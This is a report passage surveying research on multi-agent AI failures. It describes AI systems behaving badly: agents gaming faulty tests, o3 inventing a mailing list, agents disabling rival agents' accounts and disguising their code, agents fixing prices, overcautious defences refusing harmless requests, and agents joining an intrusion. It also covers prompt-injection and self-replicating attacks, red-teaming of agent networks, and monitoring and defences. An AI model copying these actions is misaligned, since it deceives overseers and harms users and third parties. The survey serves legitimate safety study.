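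In the main test, a user asked the team to look at a web page whose text led the agents to download and run a file. The reported success rates average between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. The printed figures for individual models average higher, at 49% to 77%, and range from 2% to 100%. Older injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when a user asked for it directly, but AutoGen teams built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 73% of the web tests. Stealing personal data took more steps and worked less often. On CrewAI, it succeeded in 3% to 27% of attempts through a web page, depending on which models filled which roles.

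One agent's refusal did not always protect the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted in the code that it was malicious but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the code to run.

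Triedman and colleagues treat their attack as distinct from indirect prompt injection, but both put instructions in content that an agent reads. Their comparison may therefore show mainly that a plausible error message works better than a blunt order. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may resist instructions disguised this way more often.

Instead of using a document, an attacker can offer the team an agent that the attacker controls. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini Pro to choose a flight-booking agent by reading A2A agent cards, each with a description written by the card's author. When two descriptions were about equally long but one was more positive, the models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time.

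### Prompts that copy themselves

The text in the price list passes through the team once. A self-replicating prompt also instructs each agent to copy the prompt into its output, so the next agent receives it in full.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested how injected prompts spread along chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the later ones only refined its work, for example by summarising or editing it. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary injected prompt rarely got past the second agent. A self-replicating prompt, which agents copy and pass on, kept spreading, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history. But when the attack aimed to steal data and more than three agents shared the full history, the ordinary prompt did better, probably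 because copying the prompt gave each agent one more thing to get right.

GPT-4o ignored the hostile text more often than GPT-3.5 did. But when it followed the text, it copied the prompt and carried out the task more accurately, which made it more dangerous once compromised.

The two researchers also simulated a town where GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the prompt reached all ten residents of the smallest town in 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 residents of the largest in about 10.7. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, partly according to an importance score that the model assigned, and the prompt's spread depended on wording designed to get a high score. Without that wording, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

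In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an attack through an image instead of text, in simulations of up to one million agents. All the agents ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text. In each round, the agents were paired at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image to its own album. The researchers had optimised one image so that agents would tend to pick it and then behave harmfully. After they placed it in a single agent's album, it infected nearly all the agents within 27 to 31 rounds. A million copies of one model is close to a worst case, because an image tuned to one copy works on all the others.

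A compromised agent does not always compromise the others. In a small group chat that Qiao and colleagues built with AutoGen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one agent leaked a secret, but the other two did not repeat it.

### When an infection grows

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an infection by its reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new infections that each infected individual causes while almost everyone else is still susceptible. A rough version for agents is

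R ≈ contacts per round × chance of transmission × rounds before clearance

An agent clears the infection when the hostile text drops out of its context and memory, or when someone resets the agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an infected agent contacts four others per round, has a 10% chance of infecting each, and stays infected for three rounds. It then infects an average of R = 4 × 0.10 × 3 = 1.2 others, so the infection grows. After ten generations, it reaches about 32 agents on average, counting the first. If better training halves the chance of transmission to 5%, R falls to 0.6 and the infection dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 agents.

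Luck matters a great deal when few agents are infected. If each infected agent has 12 independent contacts and a 10% chance of infecting each one, the first agent has a 28% chance of infecting nobody, and the infection has about a two-thirds chance of dying out even though R is above 1. But an attacker can try more than once, and if five hostile documents each start a separate infection, the chance that all five die out is about 13%.

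Gu and colleagues derived a threshold for their simulated agents. Let *c* be the share of agents carrying the image, *β* the chance that a questioning agent infects the agent that answers, and *γ* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

An infection lasts 1/γ rounds on average, and an agent asks the questions only half the time, so R = β/(2γ). The infection spreads if β is greater than 2γ, then levels off with a share of 1 − 2γ/β of the agents infected. An R of 1.2 would leave one-sixth of the agents infected at any time, so near-total infection requires recovery to be rare. The time needed to infect a population grows only with the logarithm of its size. With certain transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

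Any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ will eventually end the infection, but Gu and colleagues left open how to build one. *Cowpox* (2025) proposed releasing a "cure" that spreads through the same conversations. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that such cures make the agents' responses more alike and suppress the symptoms without restoring the infected agents.

Clearing an infection also depends on who controls the agents. The wholesaler can reset its own team within minutes, but if the infection has reached a supplier's agent, only the supplier can reset that agent. In Reid and colleagues' terms, the infection has moved from singular to federated governance. Until the supplier acts, its agent can keep reinfecting the wholesaler's.

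### Measuring mutation, spread and recovery

In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent extended the epidemic model to infections that begin without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* calls the first stage accidental mutation, in which an agent starts an unsafe course of action during legitimate work. As with repeated injection attempts, small risks add up. If each decision independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of a mutation, the chance of at least one mutation over 100,000 decisions is about 63%. Making mutations rarer would not prevent a deliberate attack, because an attacker can cause the first infection directly.

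For the next two stages, spread and recovery, the paper uses

R = (λ/γ) × q

Here *λ* is the rate at which an infected session passes its state to others, *γ* is the rate at which infected sessions recover or are contained, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe course. The researchers tested something close to *q*, using 20 simulated office and technical tasks, but did not measure *R*. A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals prepared the unsafe work, which consisted of a harmful request, two preliminary checks, and a harmful tool call that was ready to run. The researchers inserted this work into the tested agent's history and told the agent to continue. For comparison, they gave the agent a legitimate task and the harmful request by itself.

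| Model | Harm on legitimate task | Harm on direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out most direct requests, but completed more than half of the same actions when they looked like work in progress. The completeness of that work mattered more than its amount. In 60 further runs of GLM-5.3 Flash with a shortened history, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 runs where the remaining text included a complete tool call.

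Each percentage rests on 20 single runs, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%. The inserted history looked like the agent's own earlier work, so a message from a colleague may have less influence. The researchers did not measure recovery. DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm with shortened histories, but this was not recovery, because it timed out or stalled in all 60 runs.

The contacts in the formula may include unintended ones. Wu and colleagues examined how 14 test set-ups for agents keep parallel runs apart. With the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate containers shared a network, and a program in one could read a file from the other.

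### Microsoft's tests of agent networks

In April 2026, Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* described attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent worked for a particular person and could post in a forum, send direct messages and trade goods. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and had built up weeks of conversation before the tests.

The simplest attack was a single message presented as a game. It contained instructions to look up private data about the wallet of the recipient's owner, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first, and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent forwarded it to one other, so R was about 1 and the number of active carriers stayed level. The message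 still used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' owners.

In a second attack, the testers got one agent to post a false accusation about another, then nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which added invented evidence. Each comment made the accusation more visible and made it look better supported, so the chance of convincing the next agent probably rose as the accusation spread. A model with a fixed chance of transmission therefore doesn't fit this attack.

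Checking a story with other agents did not always help either. The testers registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each told the victim that the other two could confirm its story about an audit. Many victims handed over details of their private conversations. One victim added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, the standing instructions it loads for every task, so the text would have stayed in effect even after it dropped out of the conversation.

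In another test, the attacker asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire and, within five messages, obtained the medical schedule and emergency contact of the second agent's owner. The questionnaire did not repeat the attacker's message or reveal the attacker's involvement, so a filter looking for exact copies of the message would have missed it.

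A few agents began posting security warnings without specific instructions to, and one wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft recommends limiting how many times and how fast agents can forward a message, and quarantining suspected outbreaks. In the formula, these measures would reduce contacts and shorten the time before clearance.

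The post describes individual cases without overall success rates, so it can't show how often such attacks would work elsewhere. It does suggest that a model may resist attacks in one setting but not in another. Microsoft reported in a later post that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other frontier models were nearly immune to injection in a simulated marketplace, while models such as GPT-5 still struggled in the network tests.

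### How the shape of a network matters

The wholesaler's team is a small star, with the coordinating agent at its centre. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how far one hostile agent can shift a group's opinion from different positions, using a model that sociologists developed for people. In a simplified form, each agent repeatedly updates its belief as follows:

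new belief = s × starting belief + (1 − s) × average belief of its neighbours

The number *s* measures the agent's stubbornness. Suppose one of five agents always asserts a false claim with a belief of 1, while the other four start at 0 and have *s* = 0.2. If the hostile agent is at the centre of a star, the others hear only from it and settle at 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If everyone talks to everyone, they settle at 0.5, because they also hear from each other.

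| Position of the hostile agent | Average belief of the other four |
|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.80 |
| Fully connected group | 0.50 |
| Edge of a star | 0.33 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but Abedini and colleagues found that the full model closely matched how groups of language-model agents behaved in experiments that included attacks from the centre and the edge of a star. The wholesaler should therefore worry most about its coordinating agent. An infection can also be stopped at the centre, since agents at the edge can only reach each other through it. In a test from *BlindGuard* (2025), a defence wrongly flagged the harmless central agent as compromised, but this still kept an attack from spreading beyond it. In a real team, cutting off the centre would also stop legitimate work.

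*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimates R for unsupported claims in groups that include hostile interaction. R was 0.86 in a ring, 1.01 in a random network, and 1.21 in a network where a few agents have most of the links. Changing which agents communicate with each other could therefore determine whether a false claim dies out. This may not help very small teams. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in teams of three or four agents in six frameworks. The error reached every agent in five frameworks and an average of 89% of agents in the sixth, whether the team formed a chain, a star or a fully connected mesh.

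*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared 13 arrangements of agents in browser, desktop and coding tasks. Most were more vulnerable than a single agent, and teams of specialists were up to 3.8 times as vulnerable, even though they did better at ordinary tasks. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the arrangement, the model and the type of task, so a company would have to test the combination it uses.

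### When defences impair cooperation

An agent that refused every request from its colleagues could not spread a compromise, but it would be no use to the team. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They sent one agent a message designed to make the team sabotage the lab, and ran the simulation 36 times for each defence on each of five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how many the agents followed.

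One type of defence was an instruction to the agents to be wary of suspicious messages. The other, which the researchers call a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having safely handled a different hostile message. Both types had a passive version, which covered only refusing, and an active version, which also covered warning other agents or stopping the spread.

| Defence | Simulations without sabotage | Harmless instructions followed |
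|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions reduced sabotage but made agents reject many harmless requests. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o followed only 16.7% of harmless instructions, down from 91.7%. At the wholesaler, such an agent might refuse to send an invoice to a customer's new address. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation, so the trade-off seems to depend on the defence. However, whether agents follow odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well they work together, and the researchers did not measure how much useful work the teams completed.

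Abedini and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they made agents more stubborn, which helped the agents resist manipulation but made it harder for them to reach agreement. They propose lowering an agent's trust only in other agents that appear hostile. Changes to the system around the models may also help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 injection attacks on a six-agent system, and four architectural defences together cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

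### Evidence from deployed systems

In all these experiments, researchers planted the first hostile message or error, usually in a system they had built for the purpose. Microsoft's platform came closest to ordinary use, but it was internal and isolated, and the attackers were Microsoft's own staff. Criminals have at least shown interest in attacks that spread. One of the malicious skills on ClawHub changed the agent's prompt to include spreading the skill as a goal, but this doesn't show that the skill actually spread.

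The largest documented cases of unsafe behaviour by many connected agents had no outside attacker. Wu and colleagues summarise reports that OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in connection with an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood, two AI safety research organisations, investigated and counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The agents may have picked up the strategy from one another, but Wu and colleagues note that they could also have found the board independently or through information in their tasks.

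## Failures among interacting agents without an attacker

Agents can also produce a bad result together when nobody attacks them and each does its own job acceptably. Suppose a clerk tells the wholesaler's coordinating agent, "Marsh Foods' delivery arrived damaged. Send a replacement." The coordinating agent asks the operations agent to repeat Marsh Foods' last order. The operations agent looks up the customer's record and emails the warehouse a copy of the most recent order. But Marsh Foods has ordered six boxes of napkins since the damaged delivery, so the warehouse sends six more boxes.

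The coordinating agent's instruction was reasonable, and the operations agent carried it out exactly. A company that tested the two agents separately might find no fault in either. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the assembled system over several rounds of interaction, because many joint failures take time to develop.

### Misread handoffs

The napkin mistake happened because the agents handed off the task in ordinary language. "Last order" meant the damaged one to the clerk and the newest one to the operations agent, and nothing prompted either agent to check. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller, like most, is an executive leaving from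 head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a required field for the airport would have stopped this booking, but a required field for the order number would not have prevented the napkin mistake if the coordinating agent had filled in the wrong number.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 41.77% for specification problems, such as ambiguous prompts, 36.94% for misalignment between agents, and 21.30% for inadequate checking. The common estimate that miscoordination causes about one in three multi-agent failures comes from the 36.94% figure. The misalignment group covers agents that act against their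 own stated reasoning, drift off the task, withhold information that others need, or guess when they should ask.

These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a team fails. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has the same limitation, because it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Cemri and colleagues also used old models (GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama), all from 2023 or 2024.

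Better models may not prevent these failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that even an organisation of sophisticated individuals can fail if its structure is flawed. Reid and colleagues cite GitHub's engineers, who likewise blame missing structure in the handoffs between agents rather than weak models.

More recent experiments partly contradict this. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository, and all the resulting games were bad. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes merged, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5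 agents worked in shared files and had a high merge rate. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one chief executive, made little difference, and the choice of model mattered more.

### Errors accepted downstream

An agent can pass on a mistake even when its handoff is clear. If the reading agent misreads a price of £12.00 on an invoice as £1.20, the coordinating agent receives a plausible number and doesn't have the invoice to check it against.

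Let *x* be the share of tasks that already contain an error when they reach an agent. The agent corrects an existing error with probability *r* and introduces one into a correct task with probability *e*. The share of faulty tasks it passes on is

x′ = (1 − r)x + e(1 − x)

Suppose three agents work in sequence and each has a 5% chance (*e*) of introducing an error. If they never correct one another, 14.3% of tasks end up wrong. That falls to 12.9% if each agent corrects 10% of the errors it receives, and to 8.3% if each corrects half. Adding an agent therefore makes the output less reliable if it adds more errors than it corrects.

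The evidence suggests that *r* is low. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barrak of a sequence in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, and a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure. The formula weights all errors equally, so it understates the damage from a mistake that every later step builds on.

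An agent late in a pipeline may not check whether it has received any evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the later stages produced a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found anything substantial.

### The 93-person contact list

In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the AI Digest project, agents from several companies pursue a shared goal. Each has its own computer, email and memory, and they share a group chat. Kozobarich, an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that they also share online documents. In 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They named it "Resonance".

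AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to find a venue, made up a budget and a phone. Later, while the team was promoting the event, o3 also made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" instead of reporting that it could find no such list.

All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and listed the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version added the contact addresses of three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets in San Francisco. The agents ran for two hours a day, so the search took about eight hours of each agent's time. According to AI Digest, they gave up and recognised that the list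 had never existed, whereas Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in to end the search. The event took place on 18 June with 23 guests.

The shared file could mislead an agent that had never read o3's exchange with Sonnet about the list. Its name contained the word "export" and an exact number, which suggested that someone had taken 93 names from a real database. Any agent that came across the file could therefore pick up o3's invention without being sent a message. Reid and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the shared file system carried the belief from agent to agent without any message, because o3 did tell Sonnet to look up the list, and the agents had a group chat throughout.

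Messages, on the other hand, sometimes had no effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed all the other agents an image for the story, and they ignored it. A log of messages would have included that image but might not have included the file that led to four lost days.

AI Digest reports that o3 made things up more than the other agents, which tended to accept its statements without question and save them to memory. Using models from three companies did not prevent this. According to Reid and colleagues, the Village later removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. AI Digest's *o3's Story* dates the departure to 30 November 2025.

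### False agreement

If several agents answer a question separately and agree, a company may take their agreement as evidence that they are right. The evidence is weaker if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, June 2025) measured this tendency with multiple-choice questions. It compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. The 60% applies only to the 71 models on HELM, not to more than 350 models, as Reid and colleagues report. The study included models such as Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

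Suppose the wholesaler has two models check which of four tax categories applies to a product, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The table shows how likely an answer is to be correct when both models agree on it.

| Assumption | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong 4% of the time and pick wrong answers at random | 64% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
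| Both are wrong 4% of the time and then agree 60% of the time | 64% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Both are wrong 10% of the time, on the same hard products, and then agree 60% of the time | 70% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

The 4% assumes that the two models' errors are independent. The 10% is invented, because the 60% applies only once both models are wrong and doesn't show how often that happens. Even in the last row, requiring agreement reduces the risk, since a single model would be wrong 20% of the time. But the remaining risk is almost four times what the company would calculate if it assumed independence.

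Buying models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Models used to grade other models' answers also overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

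Discussion among agents can make these failures worse. Reid and colleagues suggest that models trained to be agreeable to users also defer to an apparent consensus among agents, and each agent that defers makes the consensus look stronger. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a case in which agents reviewed one another's forecasts and abandoned a correct minority view.

Anthropic tested a related problem by distributing facts among groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while each fact showing why the other was better was known to only one agent. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost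 every time. Human groups have the same weakness, as they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

Making agents give more weight to a lone dissenter would be a risky remedy. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Giving dissenters more weight might improve an agent's results in the first test but worsen them in the second.

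### One person's data in another person's work

Suppose the sales manager tells the coordinating agent in the morning that Marsh Foods is behind on its payments and will soon lose its credit. That afternoon, after a call with Marsh Foods and a supplier, a clerk asks the same agent to send everyone a summary. If the morning's conversation is still in its context, the agent may include the credit problem as useful background. Permissions would not prevent this, because the manager is allowed to share the information with the agent and the clerk is allowed to email the supplier.

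Reid and colleagues trace such leaks to training. Developers mostly train models to talk to one user at a time, so the models learn little about tracking who may know what. Reid and colleagues cite Mireshghallah and others, who found that models disclosed private details in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several participants, even when the prompt included explicit privacy instructions. That paper first appeared in 2023 and was revised in June 2024, so it doesn't measure current models. They also cite a 2026 study by Yang and others, which suggests that the problem persists. The models in that study became much worse at withholding information as conversations grew longer, so a test with a single question would understate the risk.

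Handoffs between agents create more opportunities for disclosure. If the coordinating agent includes the credit problem in a free-text note to the operations agent, the operations agent can't tell whether the detail is for its own use or for the email. An agent may also disclose a fact by being helpful, for example by explaining that it can't accept a Thursday delivery because the van is going to a particular competitor that day.

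### Cheating learned from a shared record

A shared record can spread behavior as well as data between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for each round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. If a function should return 6 but the test requires 7, an agent can cheat by writing code that returns 7 for that one input. The instructions prohibited this and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

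Agents running gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, each agent could look up its teammates' code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These were live teams, so some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that invites cheating produces both more cheats to see and more agents inclined to copy them. Vaid removed this possibility by planting the records. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 96% cheated after seeing a single accepted cheat, compared with 44% of those that had not seen one. The same change raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra's went from 17% to 58%.

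The agents behind the 44% figure had seen no accepted cheat. Vaid traced much of the early cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting permission or by showing a method that works, and the experiments support both explanations. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance itself had an effect. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejecting bad work may therefore not prevent further cheating if other agents can still read it.

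Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. On the second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

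The timing of a warning also mattered. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Fourteen of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and most began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so neither maker's models are reliably safer than the other's. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, but fresh agents given only their notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents with no such history.

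Agents have also copied harmful methods from one another outside controlled experiments. OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in connection with the Hugging Face intrusion, and agents adopted exploits that others had posted there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any of these agents tried to report or stop the attack.

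### Identical choices and conflicting tasks

Agents can also act alike without copying each other, because instances of one model with similar contexts tend to make the same choice, even among thousands of options. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on the game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, `mvp-game-loop`. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

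Such coincidences become harmful when the agents share a limited resource. In one test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked for a free place 30 times a second. Checking often makes sense for one agent, but in one run these agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

When Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, they coordinated their prices. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. If the wholesaler and its competitors all let agents set prices, customers could pay more even if no one told the agents to coordinate.

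In a test that Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in real use, incompatible instructions led three copies of a model into open conflict. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. The agents soon treated one another's interference as deliberate. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. This conduct was unacceptable, but an agent working alone would have had nothing to sabotage.

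Over 120 runs per model, most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents either ended by force or did not end, while 98% of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce. In some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out before they agreed to a truce. A more capable model may therefore be better at settling conflicts but still do damage sooner.

### Spread through a shared price

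Traders affect each other through the price of a share, even if they never communicate. Suppose an agent sells because the price is falling, to limit its owner's loss. The sale lowers the price a little further, which leads another agent to sell for the same reason, and so on. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, call this "propagation without compromise", because every agent reacts correctly to a real price.

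The researchers first showed three models 108 market situations, three times each. When there was no news, DeepSeek V4 Flash often sold after a large fall if its shares were worth less than it had paid. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes sold and sometimes bought, and gpt-5.6-luna did not trade at all. The researchers then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that followed these measured habits. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders, who knew that the share was worth $100, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below that.

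In one scenario, an outside seller disposes of 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price falls until buyers take that many, which happens at a discount of 733 / 80 ≈ $9.17. This matches the 9.2% fall in the simulation without agents. If 400 agents also sell their 300 shares each within one four-minute cycle, they add 500 shares a second, and the calculated discount rises to (733 + 500) / 80 ≈ $15.41, or about 15%. The simulated price fell by 17.3% with 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek.

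The investors who owned those agents ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares. Each sale was a sensible precaution as long as few others were selling.

The effect depends on the model and on the timing of the agents' decisions. With 400 agents that traded like Gemini, the price fell by 10.8%, while agents that traded like gpt-5.6-luna didn't deepen the fall. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%, but when each had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, it was 13.3%. These results come from a simulated market in a thinly traded share, and Wang and Saxena found no study that measures such spillovers among real trading agents. The mechanism predates language models. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, conventional trading programs amplified a large sale, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within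 minutes before prices recovered.

### How common multi-agent systems are

In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted companies that included online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and found that they rarely connected agents on purpose. Few therefore had systems in which these failures could occur on a large scale. The sample was small, since the acknowledgements name only ten people for advice on industry practice. Anthropic, which has more reason to promote such systems, also describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy".

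When companies use several agents to serve customers, one agent typically directs the request to a specialist agent and passes on the whole conversation. Often only one agent is active at a time. Agents in this setup have fewer chances to misread a handoff than agents in the free discussions used in many experiments, so the experimental failure rates probably overstate the risk in these products.

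Companies have some incentive to connect more agents. In a search for software flaws, 45 coordinating Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computing effort. About half of the 266 were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the areas that both searches covered, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so a company might want to use both.

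Agents can also interact without anyone planning a multi-agent system. According to Wang and Saxena, the online broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. Any two of these agents that trade the same stock read and move the same price, even if their owners never connected them.

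## Reconstructing where data went

Suppose a supplier tells a wholesaler that Marsh Foods has £40,000 of credit. Nobody at the wholesaler meant to share this figure. The wholesaler now wants to know how it got out, what else went with it and whether it could happen again.

### What an ordinary log holds

An ordinary log has one line for each tool call, with the time, the tool, the arguments and the result. For the morning in question, it might look like this:

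| Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Search mailbox | "Marsh Foods late delivery" | Three emails |
| 10:02:40 | Read customer record | Marsh Foods | Contacts, orders, credit limit of £40,000 |
| 10:03:05 | Post to supplier channel | "Marsh Foods has 40k of credit with us, so please put order 4471 first" | Posted |

The log has no column for why the assistant included the limit, and the remedy depends on the reason. If one of the emails contained a request for it, the company should look into the sender, but blocking a sender won't help if the assistant included it without being asked.

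The log also ends at the company's boundary, so only the supplier could have a record of whether its agent passed the post on. *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?* (Shapira, 2026) notes that a chain of agents may leave traces in several platforms' logs, none of which covers everything the agents shared. Shapira co-founded Reco, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, but researchers describe it too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people routinely copy an agent's output into reports, emails and support tickets, which removes the record of how the agent produced it. The paper lists as an open problem how companies that each hold part of the trace could reach a joint finding.

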